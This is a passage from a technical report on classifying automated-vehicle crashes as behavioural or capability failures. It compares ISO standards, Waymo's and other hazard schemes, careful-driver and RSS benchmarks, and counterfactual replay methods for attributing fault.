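The boundaries between these classes are unclear, however. Ploeg and colleagues say that SOTIF takes the vehicle's decision-making into account, so a bad decision could go in either class. They made behaviour a separate type because they doubted that the final version of ISO 21448 would cover it. They had written the paper by 2018, when ISO 21448 was still a draft and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 had yet to come out, and it appeared online about three years later. The published ISO 21448 does mention decision-making algorithms,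 which removes part of the original reason for a third type. "Intentionally programmed" also describes a trained network poorly, because a car can learn from recordings to roll through stop signs without anyone intending it to.

Liu and colleagues avoid that difficulty by asking only whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when the system is working fully, however the developer produced those decisions. They divide the decisions into reactive behaviour, which is how the vehicle avoids or reduces a danger it meets, and interactive behaviour, which covers the dangers it exposes itself to and any further incidents its actions cause. A car that brakes hard for a vehicle cutting in, and is then struck from behind, has reacted in time but may have interacted badly if gentler braking would have been enough. The failure in the van collision was interactive because the car exposed itself to a danger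 it could have avoided.

Liu and colleagues argue that the existing standards are "vehicle-centric", and that functional safety and SOTIF do not address how a vehicle reacts to and interacts with other traffic. They built two tests to fill this gap. Their criticism overstates the gap in ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, which has clauses on planning. It is fairer as a criticism of the standard's emphasis, since its examples of performance insufficiency are all limits on sensing, computing or actuation.

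Liu and colleagues' definition of behavioural safety requires the system to be "functionally sufficient and free of errors". In ISO's vocabulary, a car with no rule for hidden pavement has a functional insufficiency, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude the van collision. They presumably mean that perception and control are good enough for the situation, which would make the van collision one of the clearest examples of a behavioural safety failure.

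### Classifying by the driving displayed

Waymo's scheme has a behavioural category too, but it works differently. Favarò and colleagues divide the hazards of the company's driverless service into three categories:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform. An example is a blind spot that results from the type and position of the sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from the system's "displayed driving behavior, whether intended or unintended/unforeseen". An example is getting too close to other road users.
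- In-service operational hazards come from running vehicles in a complicated world and do not fit the other two categories. Badly secured cargo is one example, and a malicious person getting into the vehicle is another.

Waymo uses the categories in its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The company sets criteria for acceptable risk in each category and examines behavioural hazards along five dimensions.

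Waymo calls a hazard behavioural based on the behaviour the car displays, whatever caused it. The late recognition is a behavioural hazard because the car drives at a pedestrian. The weak brakes also count, since Favarò and colleagues add that an electronic malfunction can trigger a behavioural hazard. All three events are therefore behavioural in Waymo's sense, whereas only the van collision is behavioural for Liu and colleagues.

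Favarò and colleagues warn that their architectural, behavioural and operational hazard categories do not correspond one to one with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and cybersecurity, respectively. ISO 21448 concerns can affect which sensors a company selects, and security weaknesses can come from the architecture as well as from operating practices. The categories also overlap with one another, but Waymo keeps them because they help it divide the work among its teams.

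Their account of how harm comes about, adapted from the ISO standards, explains the disagreement over what "behavioural" means. It runs as follows:

triggering condition → hazardous behaviour → hazard → hazardous event → harm

The trigger can activate a fault or a functional insufficiency, or it can involve misuse or an attack. A hazard becomes a hazardous event only if the scenario exposes the vehicle to conditions in which harm is possible, and harm follows only if nobody brings the event under control. In the van collision, the parked van hides the pavement, and the car keeps its speed because its policy has no rule for hidden pavement. The exposure comes when the child steps into the road, and neither she nor the car has time to avoid the impact. The late-recognition case starts with a perception limit instead, but the sequence is much the same from the hazardous driving onwards. Waymo's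 label describes the driving, whereas Ploeg and colleagues and Liu and colleagues label the cause and so do not class a missed pedestrian as a behavioural problem. This report calls it a capability failure.

There is a good case for Waymo's approach. A pedestrian is in equal danger whatever made the car fail to slow, and a company deciding whether its service is safe enough needs to count all such driving. An observer can also apply the label just by watching the car, and it will not change if investigators later revise their view of the cause. But the label doesn't identify what to repair. It also makes counts of behavioural events hard to compare, because Waymo's definition includes every missed pedestrian, while Liu and colleagues' should exclude them all.

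Ploeg and colleagues took their definition of behavioural safety from an earlier Waymo report, which concerned how a system "should behave normally in its environment". By 2023, Waymo's behavioural category also covered abnormal behaviour.

### Behaviour first, cause afterwards

Analysts can use both definitions if they apply them in order. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) suggest first analysing hazards at the level of behaviour, without deciding whether the cause would be an electronic failure, a sensor, an AI component or the specification. The analyses specific to each standard come afterwards. This is a position paper by researchers at TU Braunschweig and engineers at several companies, including Mercedes-Benz.

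Nolte and colleagues illustrate the method with a case much like the van collision. An automated vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles on a straight city street, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. They first analyse the hazard at the level of behaviour and find that the vehicle is following its lane too fast to stop in time. Using ISO 21448, they then find that the vehicle cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, because its specification leaves out hidden areas where pedestrians might be. They propose adding such areas to the vehicle's model of the world and requiring the vehicle to be able to respond to pedestrians it cannot see. If trained networks handle perception and decisions, the training data also need labels for the hidden areas.

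Nolte and colleagues name the presence of a pedestrian in the hidden area as the triggering condition, but this is doubtful because the hazardous behaviour they identify is the vehicle's speed, and the vehicle would drive at that speed with nobody there. It makes more sense to treat the row of parked vehicles as the trigger, and the pedestrian as the exposure that turns a hazard into a collision. The choice matters when an investigator searches a fleet's records, because a search for hidden pedestrians who stepped out may return a single crash, while a search for fast passes beside parked vehicles will return every instance of the same behaviour.

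Developers cannot foresee everything a vehicle will meet on public roads or fully predict how road users will interact over time, so they are uncertain about what safe behaviour is. The main argument of Nolte and colleagues is that this uncertainty exists however developers build the system, with or without AI. If a developer replaced a neural planner with written rules, somebody would still have to decide how fast to pass a parked van. AI also brings its own difficulties. Engineers cannot easily follow how a large network reaches its output, a slight change in the input can alter that output a great deal, and the training data may not cover all the situations that matter.

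The distinction helps with the van collision. The developer may never have decided what the car should do there, or may have decided correctly but trained a network that does something else. An investigator who blames the crash on "the AI" could miss a gap in the requirements that would reappear in any replacement software.

The distinction between flaws in the definition of safe driving and flaws in its implementation is harder to apply to an end-to-end network trained mainly on human driving. If the developer never wrote down how to treat parked vans, the recordings of human driving serve as the specification, so a flaw in them is a flaw in both the definition and the implementation. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge a link, since uncertainty about the open road also raises the question of whether the training data are representative. Their worked example is hypothetical, and they describe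 the method as a starting point that needs further research and validation.

### A scheme built on human crashes

A scheme from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States starts from human drivers' errors. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby asked in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020) which of today's crashes would remain if self-driving cars perceived better than people and never became incapacitated, but otherwise made the same mistakes.

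They used a national survey of 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007. According to Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, the survey took in crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which somebody called the emergency medical services and at least one vehicle needed towing. Weighting made the sample represent about 2.2 million crashes across the country. The researchers sorted the driver-related factors into five categories, for which IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives examples:

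| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, blocked view, late recognition of a hazard | 23% involved only this category |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast for conditions, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23% |
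| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed | 17% |

The top two rows add up to the 33 per cent of crashes that better perception and freedom from incapacitation might prevent. The other 67 per cent could remain. The figures in the lower three rows refer to those remaining crashes and overlap because one crash can have several contributing factors.

Mueller describes a crash in which a driver was taking a wet downhill curve near the speed limit when her car hit standing water, spun and struck a utility pole. The rear tyres had no tread. The survey researchers recorded the worn tyres as the immediate reason for the crash and driving too fast for the conditions as an associated factor. Under a scheme that allowed only one cause, they would have recorded the tyres and left out the speed.

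Four of the categories roughly match the stages of perception, prediction, planning and control. One difference is that the study puts choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre under execution, whereas in an automated vehicle that choice is part of planning. The study puts a blocked view under sensing and perceiving, so the van collision would probably get two entries, one for the blocked view and one for the speed. It would then count among the crashes that better sensors alone do not prevent.

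Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, objected on the day IIHS announced the study. It argued that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* quotes a blog post in which PAVE compared the study's assumption to "saying that a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) attributes 38 per cent of the crashes to speeding and breaking traffic laws. Adding these to the 34 per cent then in the headlines brings the preventable share to 72 per cent.

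The objection is reasonable, but 72 per cent is probably too high an estimate of what obeying the law would achieve. The 38 per cent is the sum of speeding (23 per cent) and illegal manoeuvres (15 per cent), so a crash that involved both counts twice. Some of the crashes also involved a misjudged gap or a bad evasive manoeuvre, and a law-abiding car that made the same mistake could still have crashed.

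Mueller and colleagues concluded that the crashes would persist if designers program vehicles to make errors like those of human drivers. They argue that speeding and illegal manoeuvres reflect drivers' preferences, so designers will have to put safety ahead of occupants' preferences when the two conflict. Mueller restated this position in 2022, adding that obeying traffic law is only a starting point and that the vehicles also need defensive driving strategies. IIHS gives the example of driving more slowly than a human would where there are many pedestrians or the view is poor, which the car in the van collision failed to do.

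PAVE and the researchers disagree mainly about what developers will choose to build. PAVE relied on what its members said about their own culture and practices. Tesla's rolling stop and "Mad Max" profile suggest that the researchers had reason to worry, although both features were for cars with a human supervisor.

Waymo's record so far is more favourable to PAVE. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later IIHS study, found that Waymo's driverless cars had a 68 per cent lower rate than human drivers in the same areas of crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. The result does not refute the estimate of a third, which applied to cars that take risks as people do. The study covered one company's vehicles in mixed traffic, excluded motorways, and included 64 Waymo crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than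 people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. The data end in December 2024, so they mostly or entirely predate Waymo's more assertive driving style.

Teoh and colleagues also caution that a service is not "safe" merely because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers, since the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, but that doesn't show whether the car perceived badly or decided badly in those ten.

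### Matching the scheme to the job

An investigator can record the displayed driving in a crash, as Waymo defines it, and then record the cause separately as a component fault, a capability failure, a behavioural failure or a combination. The investigator can leave the cause blank until the evidence is available. This method combines Waymo's definition with the order of analysis that Nolte and colleagues recommend, but no standard requires it.

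| Scheme | Van collision | Late recognition | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Outside its scope, unless code departed from its specification | Outside its scope | Finding and controlling malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficiency of specification, or performance insufficiency if a trained planner ignored a sound one | Usually performance insufficiency | Finding fault-free hazards during design and operation |
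| Favarò and colleagues (Waymo) | Behavioural hazard | Behavioural hazard | Building a safety case and recording driving before the cause is known |
| Ploeg and colleagues (Singapore) | Behavioural safety | SOTIF | Organising a government's approval process |
| Liu and colleagues | Behavioural safety, interactive | Outside the class | Outside testing of a vehicle's decisions |
| Nolte and colleagues | Inadequate speed, then a gap in the specification | Failure to yield, then a performance insufficiency | Analysing hazards before the cause is known |
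| Mueller and colleagues (IIHS) | Sensing and perceiving, plus planning and deciding | Sensing and perceiving | Estimating which human crashes automation could prevent |

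## Setting the standard the driving is judged against

Calling a collision a behavioural failure implies that the vehicle could have driven acceptably but did not, so an investigator has to know what acceptable driving would have been. Weak brakes are easier to judge, because an engineer can measure their force and compare it with the specification. The developer's specification is a poor standard for driving decisions, however, because it can itself be defective, as it was when Tesla specified that its cars could roll through stop signs.

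Safety engineers leave it to society to judge which risks are acceptable. ISO 26262, as Favarò and colleagues quote it, defines an unreasonable risk as one judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A developer turns this into an acceptance criterion, such as causing fewer injuries than human drivers do, and then into a validation target, a value it can use to argue that it has met the criterion. Such a criterion works for a whole fleet but cannot settle whether one car passed one van too fast, since a fleet with an excellent record may still do that every day. The investigator needs a standard for a single piece of driving, and the available ones give different verdicts on the van.

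### Traffic law

Traffic law is the obvious standard to start with because it is public, it binds human drivers too, and a tester can check compliance with much of it by comparing the car's speed with the limit or its position with a stop line. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 automated-vehicle specialists for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, and several valued obedience to the law partly because it makes a vehicle predictable to everyone else.

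But the car in the van collision was within the speed limit. Drivers usually also have a general duty to take due care, and a court might well find that a human who drove that way had broken it, but someone would still have to decide how much care was due. Some driving breaks the law but endangers nobody, such as edging over a solid line to avoid a fallen branch on an empty road. A breach is good evidence of a behavioural failure, but an investigator who looks only for breaches will miss cases like the van collision.

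### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers in Britain and at the United Nations have chosen a broader standard, the driving of a careful and competent human. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The government published a draft in June 2026 as part of a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

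The UN regulations whose approval UN News reported in June 2026 use nearly the same words. According to the British consultation, they require an automated system to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that delegates passed identical rules in two votes because the United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement under which countries accept each other's vehicle approvals. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date only about a month away, but a United Nations treaty notice (2026) still called the text a draft regulation at the end of July, so January seems more likely.

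A competent driver has the skill to drive well, and a careful driver uses it. This is close to Evans's distinction between what drivers can do and what they actually do. The British government makes the same distinction when it says that average drivers include people who have the skills but are not always careful. WAM's summary of the UN rules mentions only a "competent human driver", omitting "careful", the word that matters most for behavioural failures.

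Some people think the standard should be higher. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault crash, or safer than the average driver. Respondents all wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but were otherwise divided. When the government at the time proposed the first option, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Critics consider it unambitious for a machine with such capabilities. Developers answer that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured. The present government agrees, and points out that some people listed many of the same behaviours for a better-than-careful driver as others did for a careful one. It also expects a stricter British rule to delay vehicles that could prevent injuries.

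The draft consists of ten principles about behaviour. The car that passed the van satisfies the principle on obeying traffic law but fails the one on hazards. That principle covers potential as well as existing hazards and calls for timely action to avoid harm. It does not specify a speed, so two investigators who agree that the car should have slowed could still disagree about whether 25 mph would have been slow enough.

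The government considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. It expects driverless services in Britain to be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Officials can also test behaviours before they authorise a vehicle, whereas collision figures become available only afterwards. The government thinks the principles would also help it judge a particular collision, although their main purpose is authorisation.

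Some authorities have tried to define the careful driver more concretely. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch approval body, RDW, is considering a definition that requires the driver to be good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British agencies have adapted the framework that human examiners use in driving tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed at the UN that guidance on the new rules should ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the phrase, whether through a reference driver or a set of behaviours. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN working party received a revised version of that guidance in September 2026. Much of the work of making the phrase testable therefore remains to be done.

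### Models of a reference driver

A reference-driver model replaces the examiner's opinion with a calculation. Engineers put a simulated good driver into the same scene as the vehicle and compare the results. Suryana and colleagues describe the models in the UN's 2023 guidelines, which cover a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle ahead leaving the lane, and a vehicle ahead slowing down. A system that outperforms the model on measures such as time gap and time to collision counts as safer than a competent and careful human. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an attentive human, and has used it to estimate how such a driver would have fared when one of its cars collided with a child in Santa Monica.

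The method gives the same answer every time, and it allows for crashes that no human could have avoided. Its weakness lies in when the simulated driver takes over. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph when the child steps out 12 metres ahead. It responds in half a second, brakes at 6 m/s² and hits her at about 24 mph. A human who takes a full second to respond would still be travelling at 30 mph on reaching her, so the car does well by comparison.

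Suppose the reference driver instead slows to 20 mph on seeing the van, as a careful person might. With the same one-second response and the same braking, this driver hits the child at about 15 mph, and the car's impact speed of 24 mph looks bad. At 20 mph, the car would have stopped in about 11 metres and not touched her. The car's driving is identical in both comparisons. Giving the reference driver the car's speed tests how well the car reacts, which is mostly a matter of capability, but not its choice of speed. To judge behavioural failures, the comparison has to start early enough for the reference driver to choose a speed as well.

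The reference driver may also be less competent than the name suggests. One way to check is to run the model through recordings of near misses that human drivers escaped. If it crashes in many of them, a vehicle could outperform it and still drive worse than those people did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because a collection of near misses leaves out the drivers who crashed. A model can also set the standard too high. If it reacts faster than any person could, ordinary good driving will look like failure.

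The choice of human data matters for the same reason. Under the British draft, any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and who drive in comparable places. A model fitted to an unselected sample of drivers will reproduce their bad habits, as a planner trained by imitation does.

### A formal model: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some engineers prefer a formula to a simulated person. The best-known formal model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. It defines safe distances ahead and to the side that an engineer can verify mathematically. For one car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

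d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

where

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, whose driving is in question;
- v_f is the speed of the front car;
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply once it responds;
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake.

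The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming pessimistically that it is still accelerating. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward while it stops. If the assumptions hold, a rear car that keeps this gap can stop without hitting the car in front.

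Take two cars travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

| Response time ρ | b_min | Rear car before braking | Rear car braking | Front car braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10.25 m | 55.1 m | 25 m | 40.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10.25 m | 36.8 m | 25 m | 22.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 21 m | 40.3 m | 25 m | 36.3 m |

A car following at 30 metres passes under the assumptions in the second row and fails under those in the other two. In the worst case, where the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a follower that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops with 8 metres to spare, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² hits the front car at about 9 m/s (20 mph). The formula does not determine which follower the investigator should assume. Someone has to choose b_min, and a developer who wants shorter gaps has an incentive to choose a high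 value.

The choice of values is not entirely arbitrary, because b_min partly describes the car. Braking logs will show whether the car reaches 6 m/s² within half a second, which it may not do on a wet road. There can also be good reasons to plan on gentler braking than the car can manage, such as protecting the vehicle behind. b_max is harder to check because it describes what somebody else's car might do. An investigator can at least fix the values before looking at the gap, publish them, and report whether a reasonable change would reverse the result. In this example it would, so "the car followed too closely" is a weaker finding at 30 metres than at 15.

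The following-distance formula does not apply to the van collision, because the danger came from someone who was not yet in view. A similar calculation could limit the car's speed beside hidden pavement, but the verdict would depend on assumptions about where people step out and how fast they move.

### Writing a competency so that it can be tested

*From Operational Design Domain to Action*, an August 2026 paper by three engineers at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, shows how to turn a phrase too vague for a test track, such as "responds proactively to hazards", into a requirement that a vehicle can pass or fail. It distinguishes a manoeuvre, such as steering left, from a behaviour, which has a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. A competency adds the conditions and the criteria for success, so a tester can check it. One example is changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h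 with a target gap of two seconds.

The engineers list 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for city streets, and five for freight depots and similar sites. They propose describing each by what triggers it, when it begins and ends, what the vehicle must detect, which measurements apply, and how the requirement changes with conditions such as weather.

Their worked example is a lane change on a three-lane highway at night in the rain. The vehicle has an obstacle ahead in the left lane and must move to the centre lane, where another vehicle is cutting in with an initial time to collision of 1.5 seconds. It passes the test if the time to collision in the new lane stays above a minimum, its sideways acceleration stays within what the wet surface allows, and it settles near the centre of the lane within three seconds of finishing the change. Bad weather raises the minimum, by 20 per cent in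 this example. If the dry-road minimum were 2 seconds (the engineers do not give a figure), the wet-road minimum would be 2.4, and a vehicle that moved across with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds would fail even without a collision.

All the standardised measurements proposed for this lane change are "black box" measurements, which helps an outside investigator because they need no data from inside the driving system. Measuring some of the depot behaviours does require internal data. The method also makes a failure specific, since "moved into a gap below the minimum" gives an engineer more to work on than "drove carelessly".

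The list of competencies has no entry for passing something that blocks the view. The closest entry, avoiding pedestrians and other vulnerable people at crosswalks, concerns people the car can detect. One could write the missing entry under the same five headings. A parked vehicle that hides ground beside the car's path would trigger it, and it would end once that ground came into view. The car would have to detect the parked vehicle and work out which area it hides. If the measurement were whether the car could stop before the nearest hidden point, the car would have to crawl, because the distance to that point shrinks to almost nothing as the car draws level with the parked vehicle. A usable criterion has to assume how quickly a person might emerge and how far out from the parked vehicle the car can steer.

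The engineers call their taxonomy illustrative and incomplete, and say that it sets no minimum or maximum standard of care and does not describe what Torc deploys. An investigator should therefore use the template but be wary of citing the list as a standard that a vehicle violated. The numbers in any competency need to be justified from another source. The engineers mention RSS as one possible source of thresholds, which brings back the problem of choosing b_min.

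### Predictability and courtesy

Drivers also expect behaviour from one another that the law doesn't require. The Torc engineers count courtesy, predictability and a defensive attitude as part of compliance, along with obeying the law. They warn that a vehicle that ignores these expectations can create hazards even if it obeys every law. Suryana and colleagues describe a related idea, "roadmanship", as driving safely, creating no hazards, responding well to hazards that others create, and being easy to anticipate. One of the ten British principles is that vehicles should behave predictably.

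These expectations can reveal failures that a legal check would miss. A Waymo that accelerates as soon as a pedestrian has cleared its front may have broken no rule, but the pedestrian has good reason to feel threatened. Braking hard for no visible reason is similar, because the driver behind has no warning.

Custom has two drawbacks as a standard. It differs from place to place, and one interviewed expert noted that Dutch and American cyclists behave differently at pedestrian crossings even if both want to avoid harm. Custom can also be plainly unsafe. Another expert thought that automated vehicles should obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers routinely ignore it. The same expert would let a vehicle exceed the posted limit to match the surrounding traffic if keeping to the limit would add risk. Those two opinions are compatible only if safety decides which customs to follow, which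 makes safety the main standard. Custom is most useful to an investigator as evidence of what other road users were likely to expect, and so of how much danger a surprising manoeuvre created.

### When the standards conflict

Suryana and colleagues showed their experts a case in which the standards conflict. An automated vehicle is taking a commuter to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, no safe passing zone is in view, and the opposite lane is empty for the moment. They asked the experts what would happen next and why.

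Experts who predicted that the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Some also volunteered what it should do. Only one of them, the specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said it should stay behind. Several said it should overtake, because a slow line of traffic frustrates other drivers and a cyclist may find a car close behind stressful. Across the interviews, the researchers found that experts put safety first and treated the law as binding only when it did not interfere with safety or other practical goals.

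The researchers recruited this small group through their own contacts and then by referral, and its opinions are not evidence that overtaking is safer. Some of the arguments are also weak. A car that makes a cyclist nervous can drop back, the meeting does not justify putting an oncoming driver at risk, and an opposite lane that is empty now may not stay empty. If a car travelling at 30 mph has to gain 30 metres to pass a cyclist travelling at 15 mph, the manoeuvre takes about 4.5 seconds. The car and any oncoming vehicle at the same speed would each cover 60 metres in that time, so the car needs a clear view of at least 120 metres before it pulls out. Solid lines are often there because drivers cannot see that far.

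Crossing the line is easier to justify when a delivery truck blocks the lane, because the car cannot simply follow the truck and waiting may hold up the whole street. Waymo's Ludwick described this conflict of rules. Sometimes the law itself allows an exception. One British expert in the study expected the vehicle to overtake because, the expert said, British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

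"Safety first, then the law if practical" is a risky rule to give developers, however, because it would have allowed Tesla's rolling stop, which also required good visibility and no detected traffic. A full stop takes a second or two and endangers nobody, whereas staying behind a parked truck may be impractical. An investigator could accept a breach of the law as reasonable driving only if obeying would have created a danger or a serious obstruction, and the vehicle could detect that its alternative was clear. This test is an inference from the cases above, and no standard prescribes it.

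The published standards give little help with ranking. The British draft does not rank its ten principles, although one limits the trade-offs: vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A policy that saved time for passengers and queueing drivers by endangering pedestrians would breach that principle. The Torc engineers treat safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency as constraints that all apply at once, and they know of no published framework for weighting them by situation. They cite work on planners that follow a ranked list of rules, which reduced violations in simulation. With such a planner, an investigator can at least read the developer's ranking and criticise it.

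If a verdict depends on the ranking, an honest report gives the verdict under each ranking and names the standard behind it. The verdict on the van collision does not depend on the ranking. Slowing down would have broken no law, surprised nobody and delayed the car by a few seconds, so no competing duty explains the car's speed.

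## Deciding whether a failure lay in behaviour or capability

An investigator who has chosen a standard still has to find out why the car fell short of it. No single source sets out a full procedure for this, so the six questions below combine ISO's separation of malfunctions from other hazards with methods researchers built to debug planners, replay simulated crashes and examine neural networks.

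| Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Did the driving fall short of the chosen standard? | The car's path and speed, the road layout, and a standard fixed in advance |
| Did any part depart from its specification? | Fault codes, brake and sensor tests, the software version, the requirements documents |
| What did the system register, and when? | Raw sensor recordings, object lists and planner output, all on one clock |
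| Was an acceptable action physically open to it then? | Speed, distances, road grip, the positions of other traffic |
| Would the harm have occurred with ideal perception and control but the same policy? | A replay that gives the original planner the true scene |
| Would it have occurred with an acceptable policy but the same perception and control? | A replay that gives a better planner the recorded perception, errors and delays included |

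The questions are ordered roughly by how hard the evidence is to obtain, starting with the easiest. An outsider can often judge the driving from video, but the two replays usually require the developer's software and logs.

### The standard and the specification

The standard comes first because nobody can identify a planning error without one. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) points out that engineers can check perception against the truth, such as whether a pedestrian was there. Prediction and planning have no such truth, so engineers can only measure how far a plan departs from a desired policy. If the driving met the standard, the enquiry ends, even if somebody was hurt.

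Even when a part was faulty, the remaining questions still apply to the rest of the driving, because a car with weak brakes may also have been going too fast. The investigator can replay the event with the part restored to its specification, and if the harm disappears, the fault was a cause. Planner code needs particular care, because the investigator needs the requirements documents to distinguish a rule that a bug disabled from one that nobody wrote.

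### What the system registered, and what it could still do

When a vehicle responds late to a pedestrian stepping into the road, the investigator needs to know when the pedestrian came into the sensors' view, when the system added the pedestrian to its list of objects, when the planner changed its plan, and when the brakes took hold. A delay in adding the pedestrian to the list is a capability failure. If the pedestrian was on the list and the planner kept the vehicle at the same speed anyway, the delay is usually a behavioural failure. A delay in the brakes' response is a capability failure or a component fault.

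One missed camera frame rarely explains a crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a car can make up for a momentary lapse by braking harder afterwards, but not if it keeps missing an obstacle as it approaches. The investigator therefore has to show that perception failed for too long for the car to recover.

A crash is not necessarily a planning failure just because the vehicle detected the hazard. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, classed all such crashes as planning failures when they tested DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, on a benchmark of simulated dangerous encounters. The planner crashed in 29 per cent of episodes, and it had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of those crashes. It crashed in half of the side-on encounters, although its detection was best in those.

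The figure is high, but it doesn't fully justify the label. A vehicle counted as detected if the planner picked it up at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Raising that threshold to 70 per cent lowers the share of crashes with a detected vehicle to 89.3 per cent. The planner may also have detected a vehicle but wrongly predicted where it was going, which would be a capability failure. *VLAN* (2026), a study of accessible navigation, uses a similar table to sort results by whether a model named the right obstacle and whether its planned movement succeeded. It warns that the table's four cells describe outcomes and do not fully separate causes.

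A detected hazard also counts against the policy only if the car could still have avoided it. Liu and colleagues judge this by the braking required. They grade each cut-in test by the least deceleration that would avoid a collision, and class it as infeasible if that is harder braking than any driver used in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. Seyam and colleagues used a geometric check on the training scenes they generated. They searched for a path that cleared the other vehicle by four metres after a one-second delay, and discarded the 15 per cent of scenes that had none. They did not apply this check when counting planning failures.

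The result can depend on when the test starts, as it can in the comparison with a reference driver. If the child in the van collision steps out 12 metres ahead and the car starts to brake 0.3 seconds later, stopping in time from 30 mph would take a deceleration of 11.3 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. But the system had registered the van some seconds earlier and could have slowed down then. The test should start at the earliest moment when what the system had registered called for different driving.

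### Replaying the event with one thing changed

A counterfactual test replays an event with one thing changed to see whether the harm would still have occurred. This is impossible on real roads, because each drive happens only once. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) therefore builds its test cases in a simulator, where the researchers can rerun the same world with the car acting differently. An investigator also has to use a simulator, and should first check that the unaltered replay reproduces the crash.

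The procedure needs two such replays. The ideal-capability replay keeps the policy and corrects perception, prediction and control. The acceptable-policy replay keeps the recorded errors and delays and corrects the policy. Together they give a verdict:

| Harm with ideal capability, same policy? | Harm with acceptable policy, same capability? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Behavioural |
| No | Yes | Capability |
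| Yes | Yes | Mixed, provided that correcting both prevents the harm |
| No | No | Mixed, and either correction would have been enough |

If the collision still happens with both behaviour and capability corrected, it was unavoidable under the chosen standard. If a car passed a van too fast but nobody stepped out, there is no harm to replay, so the investigator asks whether the car would still have passed too fast with the same corrections.

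"Ideal" has to mean the best the vehicle's own equipment could have delivered in that place. If the replay let the car see through the van, investigators would wrongly blame perception for every failure involving a hidden pedestrian.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, automated something close to the acceptable-policy replay. Their simulator gave a simple planner the positions of the other cars. Whenever the planner crashed, they rewound the simulation two seconds and searched for different settings of the same planner that would have avoided the crash. If they found none, they substituted a separate policy trained to avoid collisions. In 30,000 tests at an intersection, with varied behaviour from the surrounding cars, the planner crashed 388 times. Different settings would have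 prevented 177 of these crashes, and the substitute policy another 116. They classed the other 95 as unavoidable, although a better substitute might have avoided some of them.

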